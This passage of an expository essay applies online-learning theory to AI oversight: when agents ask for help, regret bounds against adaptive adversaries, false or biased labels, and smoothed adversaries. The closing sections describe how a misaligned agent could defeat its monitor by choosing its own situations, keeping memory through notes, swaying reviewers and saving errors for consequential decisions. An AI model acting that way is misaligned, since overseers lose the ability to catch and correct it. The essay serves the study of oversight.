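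Some models asked questions much more effectively than others. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that resembles the Bayesian approach. The model lists possible interpretations of the user's needs, assigns them probabilities, and asks the question that should do the most to make one interpretation clearly the most likely. With three GPT models and the same caps, this rule scored 4.6 points lower than letting the models choose their own questions, for the same demand on the user's attention. Zhang and colleagues tested only one version of the rule under these caps, so another version may do better.

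A review step that checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable. In online shopping, however, it also blocked questions the agent needed to ask, because it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. Even with no cap and no review, the agents learned only 31% of the shoppers' unstated requirements.

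These caps pose a small version of the problem of deciding when to use a limited number of checks as work arrives. They apply to one conversation at a time, whereas overseers usually divide their attention among many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically analyses the case of many agents sharing a human who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that can't continue without a missing fact should use the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. Agents with other work may have reason to ask sooner, since they can keep working while they wait, but this increases the demand on the human.

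The customer-service experiment provides little evidence about safety, because the users were cooperative simulations and a failure only lowered a score. Its cap on questions did not count confirmations that company policy required. Overseers could also exempt questions about known dangerous actions, so that an agent never has to save part of its cap for those actions.

### Paying for help

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) charges agents for every action: 18 units for a local search, 260 for an automated deep-research tool and 520 for a call to a human. Of its 304 tasks, 115 require deep research to find the answer, and another 72 need only a cheap search. Escalation in this benchmark therefore mostly means paying for better evidence from an automated tool rather than asking a human.

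Three language models used these priced tools directly. Claude Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks correctly and within budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.4% and GPT-5.4 only 3.9%. Sonnet and Gemini often overspent on easy questions. GPT-5.4 spent little but often gave up or guessed.

Wu and colleagues then varied the budget to see whether the models would adapt. Solving one of the 115 harder tasks takes about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of these tasks with a budget of 202, on one with 370, and on three with 644, so it rarely escalated even when it needed to and had enough budget. On the 72 easy tasks, Gemini used deep research once with a budget of 90, once with 240, and 14 times with 480, so it escalated needlessly more often with the largest budget.

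Overall success rates can hide such one-sided behaviour. Two scripted agents that always escalated, and could then read the correct answer, succeeded on 76% and 73% of all tasks. They succeeded on only 12% and 0% of the tasks that rewarded not escalating.

The best rule for using a limited number of checks depends on how many remain, but this benchmark shows that models may respond to a budget weakly or in the wrong direction. It provides less evidence about calls to humans, because most of the budgets are too small to allow them. Each model attempted each task only once per budget, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Wrong answers affected only the score, and no adversary chose the tasks.

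### Putting a guarantee around a language model

In most of these studies, the agent or a fixed detector decides when to ask. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, add a separate algorithm that makes the decision and adjusts itself using feedback. It aims to limit missed support, meaning the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs:

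1. Score each case for how likely help is to improve the agent's answer.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, ask. Otherwise ask anyway with a small fixed probability.
3. After asking, compare the answers with and without help. If help made no difference, leave the threshold alone.
4. If help improved an answer that scored above the threshold, raise the threshold slightly. If it improved one that scored below, lower the threshold by much more, because the random requests reveal only a few such cases.

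When the target is 10% and the agent randomly asks for help in 5% of low-scoring cases, it takes 170 useful requests above the threshold to raise it as much as one useful request below the threshold lowers it. The method combines the random checks of label-efficient learning with a moving threshold like that of adaptive conformal inference.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the algorithm asked for help far less often than the model did on its own, with a similar or lower rate of missed support. A poor score makes the algorithm ask more often than necessary, but the limit on missed support still holds in the long run. This is an advantage over a fixed detector, whose failures in an unfamiliar setting may go unnoticed.

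However, the limit applies to an average, and the algorithm learns that the agent needed help it didn't ask for only through random requests. If it makes these requests in 5% of low-scoring cases, the agent will act alone in an average of 19 cases where it needed help before a request reveals one. That may be acceptable for database questions, but not if acting alone in any of the 19 could do permanent damage.

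## Where the adversarial assumptions fail

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm works on any sequence of inputs, but it needs someone who can tell whether help improved an answer. The other guarantees covered so far also have conditions, which differ between methods even when an adversary picks the inputs.

| Method | Comparator | Who picks the inputs | Can actions change later inputs? | Who supplies labels | What the bound counts |
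|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | A rule that is never wrong | Adaptive adversary | Yes, but only errors count | Someone who notices every mistake | Wrong answers |
| Hedge | The best single rule | Adaptive adversary | Yes, but the comparator gets the learner's inputs | Someone who knows every correct answer | Errors beyond the comparator's |
| Random checks | As for the underlying algorithm | Adaptive adversary who cannot foresee the checks | As for the underlying algorithm | A human, for a random share of inputs | Expected errors |
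| Low-stakes retraining | An aligned system | Anyone | Yes, if each decision matters little | Overseers, after a delay | Lost utility |
| Rising bar for checks | The best plan with equally many checks | Adversary, within known limits on risk | Yes, but the comparator gets the same outputs | A monitor, as risk scores | Expected harm caught, as a ratio |
| Strict checker | A perfect checker | Adaptive adversary | Yes, but only errors count | An expert, after every chain | Unsafe approvals and needless rejections |
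| Abstention, known distribution | A rule that is never wrong | Chance, or an adaptive adversary | Yes, but only errors and needless abstentions count | Someone who notices every error | Errors, and abstentions on ordinary inputs |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A target error rate | Adaptive adversary | Yes, but only misses count | Someone who knows every correct answer | Misses |
| Mentor with similarity test | The mentor | Adversary, smoothed for some classes | Yes, but the mentor gets the agent's inputs | The mentor, when asked | Added chance of catastrophe |
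| The same agent, with traps | The mentor, in a separate run | The environment, in response to actions | Yes, permanently | The mentor, when asked | Lost reward |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The best possible policy | One of a finite list of environments | Yes, permanently | The mentor, when asked | Lost reward |

The last row also requires that the list contain the true environment. In several other rows, the adversary may react to the learner, but the bound still evaluates the comparator on the inputs that the learner received, so it can miss a serious kind of harm.

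### Harm that ordinary regret misses

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests. On Monday it approves a fraudulent one, and other fraudsters hear about it. For the rest of the year it receives so many well-disguised frauds that any rule would be wrong about half the time. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best rule on the requests that actually arrived, and that rule does badly too. The agent's regret can therefore be close to zero even though its first decision led to a year of errors.

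Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to account for this. Let f[t] be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The learner takes the actions x[1], x[2] and so on, and the comparator always takes the action y. Each measure starts from the learner's expected total loss and subtracts a different total for the comparator:

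- Ordinary regret subtracts the sum of f[t](x[1], …, x[t−1], y).
- Policy regret subtracts the sum of f[t](y, …, y).

In the first sum, the adversary reacts to the learner's past actions while the comparator takes a different action in the current round, a position nobody could ever be in. In the second, the comparator acts from the first round and the adversary reacts to the comparator's actions. The two measures are equal if the adversary is oblivious.

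A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by making things worse, which Arora and colleagues describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose the adversary always responds to one particular action by giving every action the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action incurs the maximum loss in almost every round, but its regret stays low because every comparator does too.

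Unfortunately, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an adversary that punishes the first action forever:

1. Pick an action y that the learner takes in the first round with some probability p above zero.
2. Charge nothing in the first round.
3. If the first action was y, charge 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise charge nothing.

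The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while a comparator that always takes some other action has zero loss. With two actions, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least one half, so its policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an adversary in place of two environments. A mentor helps if it knows which first action is safe, but the choice of comparator still matters. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's chance of survival with the mentor's on the same inputs. An action might carry no immediate risk but lead to situations in which even the mentor would survive only half the time. An agent that takes this action and then copies the mentor has no regret by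 this measure. Their later paper fixes this by evaluating the mentor on a separate run.

An adversary can also defeat a learner without permanent punishment. Arora and colleagues describe one that simulates EXP3, an algorithm similar to Hedge for learners that see only the losses of the actions they choose. The adversary sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. With two actions, EXP3 ends up choosing each about half the time and loses about 0.5 per round. A learner that always took the same action would lose far less, because the simulated EXP3 would learn to avoid that action and the action's loss would fall.

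### Adversaries that forget

A learner can achieve sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is limited. An adversary has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary algorithm to this setting by dividing the run into batches of τ rounds. The learner repeats one action throughout each batch, then gives the algorithm the average loss as if for a single round.

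After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the learner sees what that action would cost if it had always taken it. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by the batch length τ. The second accounts for the rounds in which the adversary still remembers the previous batch, and the third accounts for an incomplete batch at the end. If the memory length and the number of actions are fixed, a suitable batch length gives a bound of order T^(2/3).

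With two actions, a million rounds and the bound for EXP3 that Arora and colleagues use, the best batch lengths give these results:

| Actions the adversary remembers | Batch length | Policy regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 190,000 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 900,000 |

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a week and its users remember for a week how it treated them, the bound rules out almost nothing over a million decisions. The bound falls to 10% of the number of decisions only after about 1,270 years.

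A better algorithm would not improve the exponent on T. If changing actions carries a fee, the adversary has a memory of one, because the cost depends on whether the current action differs from the last. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, worked out the best possible guarantee for this case up to a constant factor. For K actions and a long run, it is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (log(T/K))^(2/3). Simple batching is therefore worse than the best method only by a logarithmic factor, about 5.6 for two actions and a million rounds. The learner cannot avoid most of the cost, because it has to switch to another action to learn about it, and switching incurs the fee.

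Policy regret can grow more slowly if the adversary's way of reacting stays fixed. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers an opponent that always responds to the learner's last m policies by the same rule. The result assumes that a small change in policy causes only a small change in the response, and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state of the world. The learner keeps one policy for long stretches and changes it early only if the data contradict its model. Its policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. The first assumption excludes an attacker who does nothing until the system takes one particular action and then exploits it.

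*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits the size of the adversary's reactions instead of its memory. The adversary may remember everything, but the total effect of past actions on the losses over T rounds must be at most of order √T, which is about 1,000 for a million rounds. An adversary that punishes the first action in every later round changes the loss in 999,999 of them, so this condition also excludes traps.

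### When a person's wishes react to the assistant

An assistance game models a human and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the human knows. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action that the assistant can see. The assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares the pair with the best fixed combination of a human policy and an assistant policy.

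The algorithms work if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. The pair then earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best combination's reward, minus a shortfall of order T^(3/4). No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

If the preferences can react to past play, the regret may grow linearly. The proof uses a simple game with N possible preferences, in which the human can send only N − 1 different signals. The pair earns 1 if the assistant guesses the preference and 0 otherwise:

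1. The adversary knows how likely each player is to use each policy in the current round, but not the random choices themselves. The players make those choices independently.
2. The assistant can interpret a signal as one particular preference more than half the time, but it cannot do so for two preferences at once. With N − 1 signals, at least one preference therefore has a chance of at most one half of getting through.
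3. The adversary picks that preference, so the pair earns at most 1/2 per round on average.
4. Looking back, some preference came up in at most T/N rounds. A fixed combination that gives each of the others its own signal earns at least (N − 1)/N per round.

With three preferences and two signals, the regret is at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per round, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds. With ten preferences and nine signals, it is at least 0.4 per round.

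Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state this result relative to the best combination's full reward, but their algorithms are designed to reach only 63% of it. By the same argument, even this lower target is out of reach when there are five or more preferences. With ten preferences, the target is at least 0.569 per round, and the adversary holds the pair to 0.5.

Few users would deliberately want whatever their assistant is least likely to understand. But an assistant's recommendations may well change what its users want next, and the positive results do not cover such changes, even when users cooperate fully.

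### False labels

Many of the guarantees in the table also depend on correct labels. Suppose again that each of 1,024 rules refuses a different type of request, and a reviewer mistakenly labels an acceptable request of type 7 as unacceptable. Halving then removes every rule except the one that refuses type 7. The correct rule is among those removed, so the learner now approves the one type it should refuse. The next correct label for that type or for type 7 removes the last rule, so the overseers can at least tell that something is wrong.

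The learner could then start again with the full list, a method that Blum and Sharma (2025), in the course *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, call iterated halving. With 1,024 rules, the learner disagrees with at most 11 labels before the list is empty. The list empties only if the right rule has disagreed with a label, so each restart requires at least one false label. If m labels are false, the learner disagrees with at most 11m + 10 labels in total.

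The weighted majority algorithm wastes less of what it has learned. It gives every rule a weight of 1, follows the weighted majority, and halves the weight of each rule that disagrees with the label. Blum (1998), in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives a short proof of its bound:

1. Whenever the learner disagrees with a label, rules with at least half the total weight were on the same side. Halving their weights reduces the total by at least a quarter.
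2. After M disagreements, the total weight is at most N × (3/4)^M.
3. The right rule disagrees only with the m false labels, so its weight is (1/2)^m. The total cannot be smaller than that.
4. Solving for M gives M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

| False labels | Disagreements with iterated halving, at most | Disagreements with weighted majority, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 |
| 1 | 21 | 26 |
| 10 | 120 | 48 |
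| 50 | 560 | 144 |

The mistake bound limits the learner's disagreements with the labels. When a label is false, the learner makes a real error by agreeing with it, so real errors can exceed disagreements by up to m, the number of false labels. With 50 false labels, weighted majority makes at most 194 real errors.

A randomised version in Blum's survey lowers the limit of 144 disagreements to about 83 in expectation. As *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) notes, early work showed that the best possible bound is m + log N up to a constant factor, so the remaining gains are limited.

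An algorithm that tolerates false labels learns more slowly from true ones. Suppose all 1,024 rules still have equal weight, and the unsafe type arrives repeatedly. Halving approves it once, but weighted majority approves it ten times, because the 1,023 other rules outvote the right one until their weights have halved ten times. If one approval could do permanent damage, overseers may do better to have a second reviewer confirm each label than to use an algorithm that tolerates false ones.

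False labels also do more damage when overseers check only a few requests. Suppose humans label a random 1% of a million requests, and 1% of their labels are false. The learner receives about 100 false labels, so it disagrees with at most about 265 of the labels it sees. Each checked request represents 100 requests, so the limit over the whole run is about 26,500 disagreements. If every label were correct, the limit would be 2,400.

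### Biased overseers

The bound for weighted majority is useful when false labels are rare, but a reviewer with a consistent bias can produce thousands of false labels, all wrong in the same direction. Suppose reviewers always approve a type of request that they should refuse, and this type makes up 3% of a million requests. The right rule disagrees with 30,000 labels. If another rule in the class reproduces the reviewers' judgement exactly, weighted majority disagrees with the reviewers at most 24 times. It therefore makes almost 30,000 real errors, and more labels from the same reviewers would not help.

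In *Robust Online Classification* (2023), the learner sees only noisy labels but is judged by how often its predictions differ from the true rule. In each round, an adversary chooses the probabilities of the noisy labels from a set that depends on the input and the true answer.

The learner can recover the truth only if the labels depend on it. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the acceptable requests of some type and 60% of the unacceptable ones. They approve most requests either way, but a learner given these rates can still infer from many labels which kind the reviewers are labeling. If the reviewers approve 95% of both kinds, no number of labels will distinguish them.

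Learning the rates requires a source of truth free of the reviewers' bias, such as refunds that later prove fraudulent. The method of Montreuil and colleagues can correct a biased expert because it receives the true outcome in every round. A second panel of reviewers with the same training and instructions would probably repeat the bias.

### Smoothed adversaries

In other respects, the adversary in these theorems may be far stronger than anything a system will meet. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, draw a comparison with the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear optimisation problems that is fast in practice but can take exponential time on specially constructed inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain such cases. In their original version, an adversary chooses any input, which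 is then changed slightly at random. In the more general version, the adversary chooses a distribution from which the input is drawn, and that distribution must not be too concentrated.

The binary search that defeats every learner on cut-off rules requires the adversary to place each score more precisely than the last. A smoothed adversary with σ = 0.01 can concentrate its probability on no less than 1% of the possible scores, so the next score falls in a range of width w with probability at most 100w.

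This makes cut-offs easy to learn if one of them is always right. The learner keeps track of the range that could still contain the true cut-off and acts as if the cut-off were in the middle. Each error at least halves the range. After 27 errors, the range is so narrow that the expected number of further errors in a million rounds is below one. The expected total is therefore at most 28 errors, whereas an unrestricted adversary could force a million.

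Haghtalab and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every class with a finite VC dimension d, even if no rule is perfect and the adversary adapts its distributions to everything that has happened. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√(Td × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ)).

For cut-offs and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,300 when σ = 0.01 and 5,300 when σ = 0.000001, so an adversary that can aim 10,000 times as precisely raises it by less than a quarter.

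An adaptive adversary is hard to analyse because its choices depend on one another. The proof avoids this difficulty by including the adversary's inputs in a larger set of independent, uniform draws. Each round's input can be generated by drawing many uniform points and accepting one in a way that matches the adversary's chosen distribution. Each point is accepted with probability σ. With σ = 0.01, drawing about 1,800 points per round gives a 99% chance that all of a million rounds have an acceptable point. All the adversary's inputs then lie among 1.8 billion uniform draws, so if few of those draws fall in a small region, few of the adversary's inputs can fall there.

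### Which limits on the adversary are enough

This definition uses a uniform distribution to limit the adversary, but the theory allows any other base distribution. Much of the literature assumes that the learner knows the base distribution. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption for learners that predict probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a request is acceptable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

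For a class whose complexity resembles that of a d-dimensional family, the regret is of order √(dT/σ). A matching lower bound for some natural classes shows that not knowing the base distribution makes some extra regret unavoidable. With d = 1 and a million requests, the rate is 10,000 for σ = 0.01 but a million for σ = 0.000001. The bound is useless in the second case because it averages 1 per request, while a learner that always predicted 50% would have an average loss of only 0.69.

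Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, ask more generally which limits on the adversary's distributions make learning possible. The answer depends mainly on how much probability the adversary can put on inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. An adversary does no harm by concentrating on a request that every plausible rule would treat the same way. Against an oblivious adversary, a class with finite VC dimension is learnable exactly when the adversary cannot keep finding new disagreements with substantial probability, no matter how the earlier ones were resolved.

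Linear classifiers can be learned if, for every weighted sum of the input features, the adversary's limits would allow a learner to learn cut-offs on that sum. The condition is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries. Blanchard and Kpotufe also show that a single algorithm can learn linear classifiers whenever any algorithm could, without knowing the limits in advance. The overseers would therefore not have to estimate σ, although without it they could not calculate how many errors to expect.

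### Seeing a sample of the input

Overseers may also know part of what is coming. *Online Algorithms with a Sample* (Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that receive a random fraction of their input before an adversary arranges the rest in the worst order. One problem it considers is set cover. In an oversight version, each available testing tool detects certain kinds of failure. Whenever a kind appears that none of their tools detects, the overseers must immediately buy one that does, and they want to spend little more than someone who knew all the failures in advance.

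With n kinds of failure and m tools, the best competitive ratio for an efficient algorithm is of order log(1/p) × log m + log n. The algorithm first buys tools for the sample, then follows a worst-case method for a while, and finally buys the cheapest suitable tool for anything left over. For 10,000 kinds, 1,000 tools and a 1% sample, this is about 41 with natural logarithms, and it rises to 73 if the sample contains only one kind of failure.

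An adversary who can alter k items in the sample can hide about k/p inputs. With a 1% sample and k = 10, a group of 1,000 failures contributes ten items to the sample on average. The adversary has a good chance of being able to replace all ten with harmless items, which leaves the algorithm with no warning of the group. Hebbar and colleagues show that this is essentially the worst case, because log(k/p) replaces log(1/p) in the ratio. As with forecasts from an untrusted monitor, bad information weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. In the example, the ratio rises from 41 to 57 when ten items are false, and to 73 when all 100 items in the sample are.

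These theorems require a sample of the actual input. A random 1% of an archive that the system is about to process would qualify, but a sample of last year's requests can't support a guarantee about next year's.

Sampling can also test whether a worst case is fragile. Banerjee and colleagues delete part of the input at random and compare the algorithm with the best plan for what remains. In ski rental, the adversary can tailor the original input to any single deletion rate and force the usual ratio of about 1.58, but it may be unable to do so at two rates with the same original input.

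In the audit example, suppose two offices use the same system, and one keeps it in service for a quarter as long as the other. Even if an adversary chooses the probabilities of the different service lives, a single randomised plan for buying the audit can achieve a ratio below 1.58 in at least one office. This is possible only if the shorter life is less than about 34% of the longer one. Other worst cases are robust. In a standard problem in computer memory management, the hardest inputs are random requests, which stay just as hard after random deletions.

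### Real shift and models that choose their own situations

Whether real data satisfy a smoothness condition depends heavily on the base distribution. If the base distribution is last year's traffic, the condition allows existing types of request to become up to 1/σ times as common next year. But anything that had zero probability last year must also have zero probability next year, so the condition excludes new types of request, which are the ones that worry overseers most.

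A uniform distribution over all possible texts covers every text, but real requests make up only a minute fraction of them. If that fraction is one in 10^1,000, the expression of Haghtalab and colleagues gives about 50,000 over a million requests for a class of VC dimension 1, and about 710,000 for dimension 100. Classes rich enough to judge text probably have a dimension much higher than 100.

Measurement error can make a smoothness condition realistic for physical quantities, since nobody can set a sensor reading to the billionth of a degree, but an attacker who writes a prompt controls every character. People who test how large a refund a system will approve also run something close to a binary search. Because money comes in whole cents, though, a search between $0 and $1,000 ends within 17 steps even without smoothness. For a single score, rounding may therefore protect better than an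 assumption about the attacker.

These assumptions are even less likely to hold for a capable AI agent, because it helps choose its own inputs. A coding agent decides which files to open and which commands to run, so it may be able to create one exact situation. It can also leave notes for itself, so its memory has no natural limit. If the agent is misaligned, the overseers' monitor is the learner and the agent is the adversary. Bounds that hold against an adaptive adversary, such as those for halving and strict checkers, still apply if the labels are correct. The guarantees for abstention with an unknown distribution no longer apply, because they require an oblivious adversary.

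The agent might also affect the labels. If it learns to write explanations that reviewers find convincing, the false labels they give it will be more like a consistent bias than occasional slips. Like Christiano's predictor, it could also save its errors for the decisions that matter, and no bound on the total number of errors would prevent that.

Even so, most agents are probably weaker than an adversary that knows everything except the next coin flip. Overseers can also limit an agent's power by assigning its tasks at random instead of letting it choose them, keeping the monitor's rules secret and checking the agent's work at unpredictable times. Resetting the datacentre between runs, as in the debate safety case, removes the effects of the agent's earlier actions on the machines, though not on the people who have read its papers.
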